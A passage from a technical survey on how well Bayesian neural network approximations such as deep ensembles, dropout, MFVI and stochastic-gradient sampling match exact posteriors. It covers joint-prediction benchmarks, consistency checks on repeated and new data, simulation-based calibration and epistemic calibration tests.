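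A deep ensemble is therefore best treated as an approximation whose accuracy has to be measured in each case. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, its predictive distribution was reasonably close to the HMC reference, and closer than that of MFVI. As members are added, the ensemble converges to the distribution of networks that the training procedure produces. Outside special cases such as the linear one, no general result shows that this distribution is the posterior.

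## Joint predictions on synthetic data with a known source

The CIFAR-10 comparisons with HMC scored predictions one image at a time, which can hide errors in epistemic uncertainty. Scoring predictions of several labels jointly exposes those errors. With synthetic data, researchers also know the correct prior and can score joint predictions against the process that produced the labels.

### Two beliefs about a coin

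Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Distributions*, illustrate the problem with a coin. One person thinks the coin is weighted, so that each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. Another thinks both sides have the same face, which is heads with probability 2/3. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, so scoring single tosses cannot distinguish the two beliefs. But the probability of ten tails in a row is about 1 in 59,000 under the first belief and 1 in 3 under the second.

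The difference matters to anyone who bets repeatedly. Suppose a gambler makes 100 one-dollar bets on heads at even odds. The expected profit is about $33 under either belief. The chance of ending with a loss is below one in a thousand under the weighted-coin belief, but under the trick-coin belief there is a one in three chance of losing all $100.

A joint prediction also determines how a person would update the second prediction after learning the first label, since $p(y_1,y_2)=p(y_1)\,p(y_2\mid y_1)$. After one tail, the person who believes the coin is weighted still gives heads a probability of 2/3, while the person who believes it is a trick coin gives heads a probability of zero. Their joint predictions differ because the first person's uncertainty is all noise and the second's is all epistemic, and we can see this without splitting the uncertainty into two parts.

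A BNN makes a joint prediction for $\tau$ inputs by using each sampled set of weights for all of them:

$$\hat p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau\mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta_m).$$

If the sampled networks disagree, the predicted labels depend on one another, as they do for the trick coin. An ordinary trained network has only one set of weights, so its predicted labels are independent, like tosses of the weighted coin.

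### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed to score joint predictions on classification problems with two inputs and two classes. For each problem, the testbed draws a random network with two hidden layers of ReLU units and uses the network's class probabilities to generate labels for random inputs. Each method trains on some of these labelled points and predicts the labels of others. The results are averages over many random networks, several training set sizes and three noise levels.

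The score is the KL loss,

$$d_\tau=\mathbb{E}\left(\log\frac{p(y_{1:\tau}\mid x_{1:\tau},\text{source})}{\hat p(y_{1:\tau}\mid x_{1:\tau})}\right),$$

where the source is the random network that generated the labels, $\hat p$ is the method's prediction and $y_{1:\tau}$ stands for $\tau$ labels together. A loss of 0.13 for one label means that the method typically gives the label that occurs about 88% of the probability the source gives it.

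No method can bring this loss to zero, because a finite training set doesn't identify the source. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, split the loss into two parts:

$$d_\tau=\underbrace{I(y_{1:\tau};\text{source}\mid x_{1:\tau},D)}_{\text{the same for every method}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\hat p)\big)}_{\text{distance from the exact predictive}}.$$

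Here $\bar p$ is the exact posterior predictive distribution under the prior that generated the random networks. The second part is zero only when $\hat p$ equals $\bar p$, so exact inference with that prior is optimal by construction.

The table gives the results for four methods. The sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics.

| Method | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels | Ten-label loss above the sampler's |
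|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | about 0.13 | 0.947 | 0 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | about 0.13 | 1.015 | 0.068 |
| Deep ensemble | about 0.13 | 1.356 | 0.409 |
| MFVI | about 0.13 | 1.375 | 0.428 |

None of the methods clearly beat one well-tuned ordinary network at predicting single labels, but they differed widely at predicting ten labels jointly. A method that treats the labels as independent has a ten-label loss ten times its single-label loss, or about 1.3 here. Deep ensembles and MFVI did no better than that, so any disagreement among their sampled networks didn't improve their joint predictions. Osband and colleagues found much the same pattern with 100 labels, where the sampler was again best and dropout was also poor.

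The first part of the loss is the same for every method, so the last column shows how much further each method is from the exact predictive than the sampler is. The deep ensemble's distance must be at least 0.409, apart from estimation error. The sampler's distance is unknown because the benchmark measures loss against the source and doesn't calculate the part that no method can remove. A long HMC run could estimate that part. The Testbed's random networks have 50 units in each hidden layer and about 2,800 weights and biases in total, and Foong and colleagues ran HMC on a network of almost the same size.

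The exact predictive in this benchmark is also based on the source's prior, not the prior each method used. Osband and colleagues tuned MFVI's prior, its number of layers, the weight on its KL term and when to stop training. The sampler's prior variance grew with the size of the training set, whereas a fixed prior would stay the same. A high loss can therefore result from mismatched priors as well as poor inference, so the table doesn't strictly measure how closely each method approximates the exact posterior under its own prior.

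One of the two ensembles adds a prior function to each member. A prior function is a random network that stays fixed while an ordinary network trains alongside it, and the member's prediction is the sum of their outputs. Training makes the sum fit the data, but far from the data the fixed networks keep the members different from one another. In a plotted example, members of the plain ensemble produced nearly the same boundary between the classes, while members with prior functions produced varied ones. Prior functions helped most when training data were scarce. However, Osband and colleagues drew them from the same process that generated the data, which gave this ensemble information about the source that the plain one lacked.

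The sampler needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other competitive methods. It trained on 500,000 batches, saved a network every 1,000 batches after the first 100,000, and averaged over the resulting set of about 400 networks.

### From joint predictions to better decisions

In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) proved that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) showed that in some decision problems, a method with a small single-label loss does no better than random guessing. They also showed that a small enough joint loss leads to nearly optimal expected rewards in any decision problem of the kind they consider.

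*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives a simple example in which a person repeatedly chooses one of 1,000 actions. The person knows that 999 of them pay a dollar half the time, and that the other either always pays or never does, with equal probability. Every action therefore has a one-half chance of paying on the next try, so a person relying on single predictions has no reason to try the uncertain action early and would take hundreds of attempts on average to reach it. A joint prediction for two tries of the same action is enough to distinguish the uncertain action from the others, because its two outcomes must be the same.

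Thompson sampling uses this kind of information automatically. It draws one set of weights from the posterior, takes the action that looks best under those weights, updates the posterior with the result and repeats. In the example, the last action always yields a reward under half of the draws, so Thompson sampling would take two steps on average to try it.

Osband and colleagues tested six methods in a larger version of the problem, called a neural bandit, in which a random network sets the probability that each action gives a reward. Each action was described by 2, 10 or 50 numbers, and there were 20 times as many actions as numbers, up to 1,000 actions. They ran each method for 50,000 steps with 20 random seeds and measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always taking the best action. Methods with a lower ten-label loss on the Testbed had lower regret at all three sizes, while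 the single-label loss had no clear relation to regret.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* reports figures for a similar experiment with 1,000 actions in 100 dimensions. The correlation between loss and regret was −0.01 for single labels (interval −0.23 to 0.21) and 0.73 for joint predictions (interval 0.65 to 0.81). So in problems where the model is right, methods closer to the exact posterior's predictive distribution also tended to make better decisions.

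These correlations are limited evidence of causation. Each point is one method with one random seed, so many points come from the same six methods. Several methods also had prior functions matched to the source, which could lower both the joint loss and the regret. Neither bandit experiment included the stochastic-gradient sampler, which had the lowest joint loss on the Testbed and would have been the most informative test of whether better inference helps.

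The second paper also tested its methods on reinforcement-learning tasks that weren't generated by random networks. Joint loss on the Testbed again predicted performance, while single-label loss had no strong relation to it. The methods differed most clearly on tasks that demand long exploration, where only two, both using prior functions, consistently solved the large versions. The Testbed's prior isn't the correct one for these tasks, so closeness to its exact predictive distribution can't directly explain their success. They more likely succeeded because they keep predictions varied where data are scarce.

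One of the two successful methods attaches a small network, called an epinet, to an ordinary network instead of using a BNN. The epinet takes a random vector and features from the larger network as input, and changing the vector changes the prediction. Osband and colleagues found that a network with an epinet made better joint predictions on the Testbed than a plain ensemble of 100 networks, even though the combined model was less than twice the size of a single network. They also proved that in linear regression with Gaussian noise, a linear epinet approaches the exact Bayesian answer as the dimension of the random vector increases. A method can therefore approximate an exact predictive distribution without defining a distribution over the main network's weights.

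### Inputs with many dimensions

The ten-label loss becomes uninformative when inputs have many dimensions. Randomly chosen inputs are then usually far apart, so knowing one input's label barely helps predict another's, even under the exact posterior. A method that treats the labels as independent therefore scores almost as well as one that models their dependence.

Osband and colleagues explain this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown chance of heads, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Unlike the exact predictive, one that treats every toss as an independent fair flip can never learn which coins favour heads. But if there are 10,000 coins and a test picks ten at random, the chance of picking some coin more than once is about 0.45%, so the expected gap between the two joint losses is only about 0.0003.

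The proposed remedy, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and fills all ten places in the test by drawing repeatedly from those two. In the coin example, tossing two coins five times each raises the gap to about 0.74.

Repeating a single input wouldn't be enough to test joint predictions. Someone who wrongly believed that all the coins shared the same unknown chance of heads would still give the right joint probabilities for ten tosses of one coin, but would wrongly expect to learn about one coin from tosses of another.

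The problem appears even in logistic regression with five input variables. Osband and colleagues compared the optimal method with one that gave every label a probability of one half. Even with 10,000 random test inputs at a time, the optimal method's loss was more than half that of the uninformed method. Dyadic sampling clearly separated the two with ten labels.

They then extended the Testbed to 100 input dimensions. Scores for ten random inputs were statistically indistinguishable from single-label scores, but dyadic sampling revealed large differences, and the methods ranked in the same order as in the original two-dimensional tests. With more input dimensions, prior functions also kept their advantage up to larger training set sizes.

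Dyadic sampling tests dependence between pairs of inputs. This is enough for a Gaussian process, because its means and pairwise covariances determine the whole distribution. It isn't enough in general, and Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a method could do well on this test but badly on a very large set of different inputs. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) still uses the measure, scoring joint predictions with ten dyadic samples.

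On ten real datasets, including CIFAR-10, the methods' performance on joint predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with their performance on the synthetic problems. Single-label scores again barely differed between methods. The correlation is encouraging for anyone choosing a method, but it can't show that the methods are close to the exact posterior's predictive distribution on real data, because real data don't come from a known prior over networks.

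Real datasets also have only one label for each input. When dyadic sampling repeats an image, Osband and colleagues assume that it would get the same label every time. Suppose two methods each give the correct label a probability of 0.9, and an image is repeated five times. A method that treats the remaining uncertainty as label noise gives five correct labels a probability of $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. A method that treats it all as uncertainty about the weights gives them a probability of 0.9, so it scores better whether or not the label was really ambiguous. The assumption is reasonable for clear images, and Osband and colleagues support it by citing the high accuracy of ordinary networks on these datasets, but it would be a poor one for images on which people disagree.

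### Correlations between predictions in regression

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) studied the same problem in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* for regression, where dependence between predictions takes the form of a correlation. If a function's values at two inputs have a high posterior correlation, an observer who measures one learns a lot about the other.

Wang and colleagues generated data from the Gaussian process that a ReLU network with one hidden layer becomes at infinite width, so they could calculate the exact posterior correlations from a formula. For each method, they calculated the correlation between its estimates and these exact values, which they call a metacorrelation. The metacorrelation compares predictions with an exact posterior, whereas the Testbed's loss compares them with the function that generated the data. They chose priors for the finite networks that approximately matched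 the Gaussian process, and gave every method the true noise level.

A metacorrelation measures how closely a method's estimated correlations follow the pattern of the exact ones, but not whether they are the right size. If the exact correlations for three pairs of inputs are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, a method that estimates 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 gets a perfect metacorrelation of 1. The metacorrelation also doesn't measure errors in the means and variances.

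The exact correlations are unknown for real data, so Wang and colleagues needed another measure. They tested the joint log-likelihood of several test outputs, but with random groups of five points it depended almost entirely on how well a method predicted each point separately. Osband and colleagues wrote that their own results refuted the claim that joint scores add little. The two findings are compatible because the Testbed result came from two-dimensional inputs and larger groups of labels. In the later work on dyadic sampling, random groups showed the same weakness once inputs had more dimensions.

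The replacement is the cross-normalised likelihood, which removes differences in the means and variances before scoring the correlations:

$$\log \mathcal{N}\big(y\mid \mu_{\text{ref}},\;S_{\text{ref}}\,C\,S_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The matrix $C$ contains the correlations from the method under test. The means $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and the diagonal matrix of standard deviations $S_{\text{ref}}$ come from a reference method. Wang and colleagues applied the formula to groups of five points that are highly correlated under the reference method. They used each method as the reference in turn and averaged the results. They proved that if the reference means and variances are nearly correct, a higher expected score indicates correlations closer to the true ones. On the synthetic data, the score agreed well with the metacorrelations.

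### Choosing data for known test inputs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether better correlations are useful. In transductive active learning, the inputs that matter are known in advance, and the aim is to label other points that will improve predictions there. With Gaussian predictions and negligible noise, labelling a point whose correlation with a test input is $\rho$ provides

$$-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$$

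units of information about the function's value at that input. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 and a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.005, even if the two candidate points have the same variance. Wang and colleagues used a version for groups of points, which avoids choosing several that would provide the same information.

Wang and colleagues kept the prediction model fixed and changed only the model that selected the data points. If one model had done both, a good result could have meant that it chose informative points or that it predicts well from any data. Every selector's labels went to the same predictor, so a difference in test performance had to come from the choice of points. That choice depends on the selector's variances, covariances and noise level but not on its predicted means, so the experiment isolates the uncertainty estimate.

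On the synthetic data, the exact Gaussian process made the predictions, so the task result can't come from the selector's predictive accuracy. Across many selectors and settings, the metacorrelation, which measures fidelity using an exact posterior, had a correlation of 0.762 with performance after one round of selection. This is therefore some of the most direct evidence that selectors with higher fidelity are also more useful when the model is correct.

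However, the result depends on how the selection rule uses the estimates. When Wang and colleagues chose points by their variance alone, performance had no apparent relation to the accuracy of the variances. That rule favours points at the edges of the input space, which may be irrelevant to the test inputs, so a more accurate variance doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. Ordinary active learning on real data often uses rules of this kind.

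The real-data experiments used eight standard regression datasets for the cross-normalised likelihood. The selection tests left out one of them because active learning gave no benefit on it. The table gives average ranks from 0 (best) to 6 (worst). The last two columns show how well five prediction models did, on average, with the data each method selected.

| Method | Cross-normalised likelihood | Selection: prediction error | Selection: log-likelihood |
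|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 1.82 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.91 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian process | 2.02 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Functional variational inference | 2.28 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Variational inference with correlated weights | 3.88 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| MFVI | 4.36 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.73 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Functional variational inference places the prior on functions instead of on weights. The Gaussian process in the table uses a standard smooth covariance function, not the one derived from a wide network.

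HMC ranked first in every column and MFVI was last in both selection tests, but the rankings for correlations and selection did not fully match. Dropout had the worst correlations but selected more useful data than either kind of variational inference over weights. The deep ensemble did much better here than on the Testbed, perhaps because the cross-normalised likelihood ignores the size of the variance, so an ensemble whose members differ too little can still score well if its pattern of correlations is right.

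HMC often selected better data than the model making the predictions did. When dropout networks made the predictions, their average error rank was 1.4 with data selected using HMC and 2.5 with data selected using dropout, so they benefited from better uncertainty estimates than they could produce.

The real-data ranking still doesn't show how close any method was to its own exact predictive. The methods had different priors, and the HMC reference was modest, with 1,000 samples from ten chains and only five simulation steps per proposal. Comparing HMC with MFVI comes closest to testing inference alone, since both used ordinary BNNs with Gaussian priors on the weights. But Wang and colleagues tuned the prior variance for HMC and fixed it at 1 for MFVI, where they found that tuning didn't help.

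## Consistency checks that need no reference posterior

Some checks of an approximation need neither a long HMC run nor data from a known source. They test for properties that every exact posterior has, so an approximation that fails one can't be exact, though it may pass and still be wrong. Higher uncertainty in a gap between clusters of data can't serve as such a check, because exact linear regression doesn't show it.

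### Repeated data

Suppose $f$ is an unknown number with a Gaussian prior of variance 1, and each measurement of it has Gaussian noise of variance 1. After $n$ measurements, the posterior variance is $1/(n+1)$, which is 1/2 after one measurement and 1/11 after ten. It is 1/11 even if all ten measurements are identical, because the model treats each one as separate evidence.

In any model, repeating a dataset $D$ $N$ times raises its likelihood to the power $N$:

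$$p(\theta\mid D\text{ repeated }N\text{ times})\propto p(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)^N .$$

One check is to train a method on $D$ and again on many copies of $D$, then compare the spread of its predictions at the training inputs. The spread should normally shrink there, because the posterior concentrates on the weights that fit the data best as copies are added. Uncertainty may persist away from those inputs, since many different functions may fit the data equally well and extra copies can't distinguish between them.

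Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that Monte Carlo dropout does not become more certain when the dataset is duplicated. Dropout training minimises the average loss over the data plus a penalty on large weights. Duplicating the dataset doesn't change the average, so it doesn't change the trained weights or, at a fixed dropout rate, the distribution of predictions. A deep ensemble that minimises an average loss with a fixed penalty fails for the same reason.

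One reply, from Gal and Ghahramani's derivation of dropout, is that the penalty should change with the size of the dataset. In *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the penalty's coefficient at a given dropout rate is proportional to $\ell^2/(N\tau)$, where $N$ is now the number of data points, $\tau$ is the precision of the noise (one over its variance) and $\ell^2$ is the prior precision of the weights. Making ten copies of the data while keeping the coefficient fixed therefore unintentionally multiplies the prior precision by ten. Scaling the penalty is also an ordinary choice in practice. For example, *The Neural Testbed* (2021) divided the weight penalty of its standard network by the number of training points.

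The reply is correct about the lemma, but it doesn't rescue dropout. Exact inference would pass the check even with the tightened prior, since a prior precision of 10 and ten measurements give a posterior variance of 1/20. Scaling the penalty correctly doesn't make dropout's spread shrink either, unless the dropout rate changes too. Osband and colleagues analysed a linear network that estimates a mean by adding up $d$ units, each kept with probability $s$. Its predictions have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation

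$$\sigma=\mu\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{ds}} .$$

The penalty affects $\mu$ but not the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\mu$. As more data weaken the penalty, the mean moves away from zero towards the measurements, and the spread grows with it.

An anchored ensemble pulls each member towards its own draw from the prior. Osband and colleagues also proved that it passes in linear regression with Gaussian noise if fresh noise is added to each member's copy of the data, because each member is then an exact sample from the posterior. Adding a fixed random prior function to each member instead of anchoring it gives the same result. Resampling the data, as the bootstrap does, isn't enough here, because every resample of ten identical measurements is the same.

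The table applies these results to the unknown number, with a measured value of 1. The dropout network has 50 units and a 5% dropout rate, and its penalty gives it a mean roughly equal to the exact posterior mean after one measurement.

| Method | Variance, one measurement | Variance, ten identical measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| Ensemble with added noise and prior draws | 0.5 | 0.091 |
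| Plain or bootstrapped ensemble | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout, fixed penalty | 0.00026 | 0.00026 |
| Dropout, penalty divided by data size | 0.00026 | 0.00087 |

In *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) tested the linear case without a penalty by training a network of 500 units on 3,200 values with a mean of 10. At a 20% dropout rate, the predicted dropout variance is 0.050 whether the values have a standard deviation of 1 or 10, and the measured variances were 0.058 and 0.076, respectively. With a wide prior and known noise, the exact posterior variance of the mean would be about 0.0003 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. Dropout's variance also grows with the square of the mean, so adding 10 to every value would roughly quadruple it, although the exact posterior variance in this model doesn't depend on the values.

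Their non-linear networks behaved similarly, but one result depended entirely on whether the last layer had a bias. When a network with this bias was fitted to a noisy constant function, all its weights went to zero, the bias produced the constant, and the estimated uncertainty was zero. Without the bias, the estimated variance was positive and equal at every input.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), who favour dropout, note in *Concrete Dropout* that its rate should fall to zero as data accumulate, and they train the rate along with the network's weights. Their objective includes the entropy of the random deletions, which pushes the rate towards 0.5. This term's coefficient is inversely proportional to the number of data points, so with more data the fit matters more and pushes the rate down. They tested a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on noisy points from a straight line.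 The rates fell from near 0.5 with ten points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic standard deviation fell too.

This makes the variance change in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount. In the linear network, the variance would fall in proportion to $1/n$ only if the dropout rate fell at roughly the same rate. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the dropout rate improves the approximation, but point out that it does not guarantee a limit on the remaining error.

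MFVI can pass this check even when its variances are wrong. Its objective sums the log-likelihood over the data instead of averaging it, so its variances shrink when the data are repeated. In the linear example with two correlated weights, the mean-field variance was a tenth of the exact one at one input. If the prior is very wide, copying the data divides both variances by the same number, so the tenfold error remains.

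### New data

Fresh observations should also reduce epistemic uncertainty, though only on average. Let $f$ be the network's output at some fixed input, $D$ the data so far and $D'$ the data still to come. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(f\mid D)=\mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{Var}(f\mid D,D')\mid D\big)+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}(f\mid D,D')\mid D\big).$$

The last term can't be negative, so the variance after seeing $D'$, averaged over the datasets the model predicts, can't exceed the variance before. The mutual information between a label and the weights can't increase on average either, because new data can't raise the label's entropy on average and don't change its entropy when the weights are known.

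A single dataset can still raise the variance. Suppose a model gives $f=0$ a probability of 99% and $f=10$ a probability of 1%, so the variance is 0.99. A signal appears 99% of the time if $f=10$ and 1% of the time if $f=0$. If it appears, the two values become equally likely and the variance rises to 25. But this happens only about once in 50 trials. In the other trials the variance falls to about 0.01, and the average over all trials is about 0.5.

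There are no such exceptions in Gaussian regression with a known noise level when the model is linear or is the infinite-width Gaussian process. The posterior variance then depends on the inputs but not on the outputs, so another observation can never raise it. Dropout with a scaled penalty fails this stricter test in the table, where its variance more than triples after ten measurements.

For other models, one can draw a network from the prior, generate data from it, run the method on part of the data and then on all of it, and average the change in uncertainty over many draws. Random subsets of a real dataset are easier to obtain but give weaker evidence, because real data may repeatedly contradict the predictions of a wrong model, and even its exact posterior could then keep becoming more uncertain.

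A method can pass the check with variances ten times too small, as long as they keep falling. Using the whole equation makes the check stronger, because the expected fall in variance must equal the variance of the updated mean. For the unknown number, a first measurement $y$ has a predictive variance of 2, so the posterior mean $y/2$ has a variance of 1/2. Adding the remaining posterior variance of 1/2 gives the prior variance of 1. A method with the right mean but a reported posterior variance of 1/20 gives a total of only 0.55, so it fails. But a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes, because its mean and variance never change.

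### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested the expectation that epistemic uncertainty in image classifiers falls with more training data and rises with more parameters. They measured this uncertainty as mutual information, averaged over test images and divided by its maximum possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1.

The main experiment used fully connected networks with two hidden layers and varied the number of units and the number of training images. For each combination, Fellaji and Pennerath trained an ensemble of ten networks and a dropout network with a rate of 0.5 and 30 random passes per prediction. They trained the networks for 100 epochs on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 200 on CIFAR-10.

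On MNIST, uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it did not rise or fall steadily with either. It was highest along a diagonal from small networks with little data to large networks with a lot. It collapsed for large networks with little data, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to peak. They call this region the hole, and it appeared with both methods. Accuracy didn't fall in the larger networks, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the collapse.

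A separate experiment trained ten ResNet-18 networks, an 18-layer convolutional design, on subsets of CIFAR-10. Above about 1,000 training images, uncertainty fell as the training set grew and was clearly higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Below 1,000, uncertainty rose with more data and differed little between the two groups.

When Fellaji and Pennerath tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, the hole also made average uncertainty lower on these unfamiliar images than on the ordinary test images. This happened for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot of data.

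The rise with more data comes close to violating the law of total variance, but it isn't proof of poor inference. The law averages over datasets generated by the model, and real photographs aren't generated that way. The training schedule could also have contributed. With the number of epochs and the batch size fixed, training on a hundredth of the images takes a hundredth of the steps. Networks that have barely moved from their starting weights often give similar, nearly uniform class probabilities, so they would disagree very little.

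### Whether uncertainty should grow with the model

The expectation that uncertainty grows with model size has a much weaker basis. Fellaji and Pennerath argue that a model with more parameters can fit the data in more ways, which should spread out its predictions. This is plausible, but it isn't a theorem. Changing the width gives a new model with a new prior, and the law of total variance doesn't relate one model's uncertainty to another's.

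A small example shows that exact inference allows any trend. Let $f$ be a constant times the sum of $M$ weights with independent priors of variance 1, and take one measurement with noise variance 1.

| Constant multiplying the sum | Prior variance of $f$ | Exact posterior variance | As $M$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $M$ | $M/(M+1)$ | rises towards 1 |
| $1/\sqrt M$ | $1$ | $1/2$ | stays the same |
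| $1/M$ | $1/M$ | $1/(M+1)$ | falls to zero |

The first row resembles the default of giving every weight a variance of one, which Foong and colleagues avoided. The second resembles the scaling that leads to a Gaussian process. So an exact posterior's uncertainty needn't grow with the number of parameters, and calling the hole an inference error would require stating the prior and calculating what it implies.

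*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that extra parameters need not make a network's predictions more uncertain when data are plentiful. They let the network represent the same function in more ways, but uncertainty about which representation is right does not affect predictions. The analysis covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a Gaussian prior, and more units than the true function needs.

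The extra units can take over part of a necessary unit's contribution to the output. If two units replace one, the first can have the original's incoming and outgoing weights multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$, and the second can have them multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$. A unit's contribution scales with the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so the two units contribute $c$ and $1-c$ of the original, and the function is the same for every $c$ between 0 and 1. The sum of squared weights is also the same, so every split has equal density under the Gaussian prior. With five inputs, $c$ has a posterior mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.19, regardless of the amount of data.

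Rügamer checked the theory on networks with 5 to 40 hidden units, using data from a network with five. Sampled weights split in almost exactly the predicted proportions. In the large-data limit, the variance of the predictions vanishes even though the weights still vary. This shows that having more ways to fit the data isn't, in itself, a reason for predictions to be more uncertain. The limit doesn't describe large networks trained on a few hundred photographs, however, so it can't explain the hole.

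There is a separate reason to expect dropout's predictive variance to collapse with width. Ziyin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic*, proved that the predictive variance of a dropout network at the training inputs goes to zero as the network widens, if it is flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly and reaches the global minimum of squared error. A wide network can average many copies of each useful unit, which cancels the noise from dropout. Minimizing squared error favors this because the error includes the variance of the predictions.

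In the infinite-width Gaussian process limit with one training point, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior variance at that point is 1/2. The collapse with width is therefore a real failure to match the exact posterior in this case. The theorem covers squared error and training inputs, whereas Fellaji and Pennerath trained classifiers and measured uncertainty on test images, so it suggests a cause for their dropout results but does not prove it.

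Tuning the dropout rate could offset some of the averaging. *Deep Insights*, a chapter on the behaviour of dropout networks, reports that the tuned rate moves towards 0.5 as models get larger. Fellaji and Pennerath's networks already used a rate of 0.5, so tuning couldn't have raised it in this way.

### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) proposed a more demanding check in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. It tests whether a method gives the right posterior on average over datasets simulated from the model:

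1. Draw weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior.
2. Use them to generate a dataset from the likelihood.
3. Run the inference method on that dataset and draw $L$ samples from its posterior.
4. Choose a quantity to compare, such as the network's output at one input, and count how many of the $L$ samples give it a lower value than $\tilde\theta$ does.
5. Repeat with many new draws and plot a histogram of the counts.

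Given the dataset, $\tilde\theta$ is a draw from the exact posterior. If the method is exact and its samples are independent, $\tilde\theta$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in their order, so each count from 0 to $L$ is equally likely. With 19 samples and 1,000 simulated datasets, each of the 20 possible counts should come up about 50 times. If the method's posterior is too narrow, the true value often falls outside the range of the samples and the histogram of counts is U-shaped. If the posterior is too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle.

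For a BNN, it makes sense to compare outputs instead of weights, and the result depends on the input. In the linear example with two correlated weights, mean-field 95% intervals would contain the true value about 99% of the time at the input $(1,1)$, where they are too wide, and 46% of the time at $(1,-1)$, where they are too narrow. Simulation-based calibration would detect both errors only if the researcher tested both inputs.

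The check could help determine whether HMC's poor coverage in Sheinkman and Wade's experiment came from the sampler or the model, which the experiment left open. When data are simulated from the prior, the model is correct by construction, so poor coverage would point to a problem with the sampler. The obstacle is computation, because every simulated dataset needs its own run of inference.

A method that returns the prior unchanged also passes this check. Its $L$ samples and $\tilde\theta$ are all independent draws from the prior, so every count is again equally likely. A method that does exact inference on half the data and ignores the rest passes too. Errors on different datasets can also cancel, because the histogram combines all the datasets.

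Comparing a quantity that involves the data, such as the likelihood of the simulated dataset, closes part of this gap. The weights that generated a dataset usually fit it better than random draws from the prior, so a method that returns the prior would give too many high counts. For the unknown number, the squared distance between the measurement and the true value averages 1, but the squared distance between the measurement and an unrelated prior draw averages 3. The repeated-data check also detects this method, because the method's variance stays at 1 after ten measurements.

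### Tests of epistemic calibration

Recent tests of "epistemic calibration" use real labels instead of simulated weights. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) treats a two-class predictor as a collection of sampled models. Each model gives a probability $h$ for the positive class, and the variance of $h$ is the reported epistemic uncertainty. The test groups inputs for which the sampled models make similar predictions and computes the share $r$ of positive labels in each group. The predictor passes if the average squared distance between $h$ and $r$ equals the reported variance.

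This sounds like a test of the spread, but the spread cancels out. If $\bar h$ is the average of the sampled predictions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big((r-h)^2\big)-\mathrm{Var}(h)=(r-\bar h)^2 .$$

The right-hand side depends only on the average prediction. The spread affects how the test groups inputs, which makes the test stricter than ordinary calibration. Within a group, however, any amount of spread passes if the average matches the label frequency. Suppose every model in one predictor gives a probability of 0.7, while half the models in another give 0.5 and half give 0.9. If 70% of the labels are positive, both predictors pass, although the first shows no epistemic uncertainty. A score for joint predictions could distinguish them.

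The test therefore measures whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, which doesn't establish that they match the exact posterior's predictions. An exact posterior passes on average over problems drawn from its own prior, but so do predictions from the prior alone. On a real dataset, an exact posterior can fail because the model is wrong.

*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether some weighted average of a set of predictors is calibrated, where the weights can vary between inputs. This test also compares predictions with label frequencies, and a needlessly wide set passes it easily. For example, if the set's predictions include both 0 and 1 at every input, some average of them always equals the true probability.

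Hoarau's experiments illustrate how the result can depend mostly on the model. On simulated data that suited a straight boundary between the classes, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated by this measure. On CIFAR-10, which Hoarau compressed with another network and divided into ten two-class problems, it was the second worst of the methods designed to report this kind of variance, while Monte Carlo dropout was among the better ones. The posterior of logistic regression is comparatively easy to sample accurately, and Hoarau attributes the poor result to the model's linear boundaries.

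## Evidence from active learning and other sequential choices

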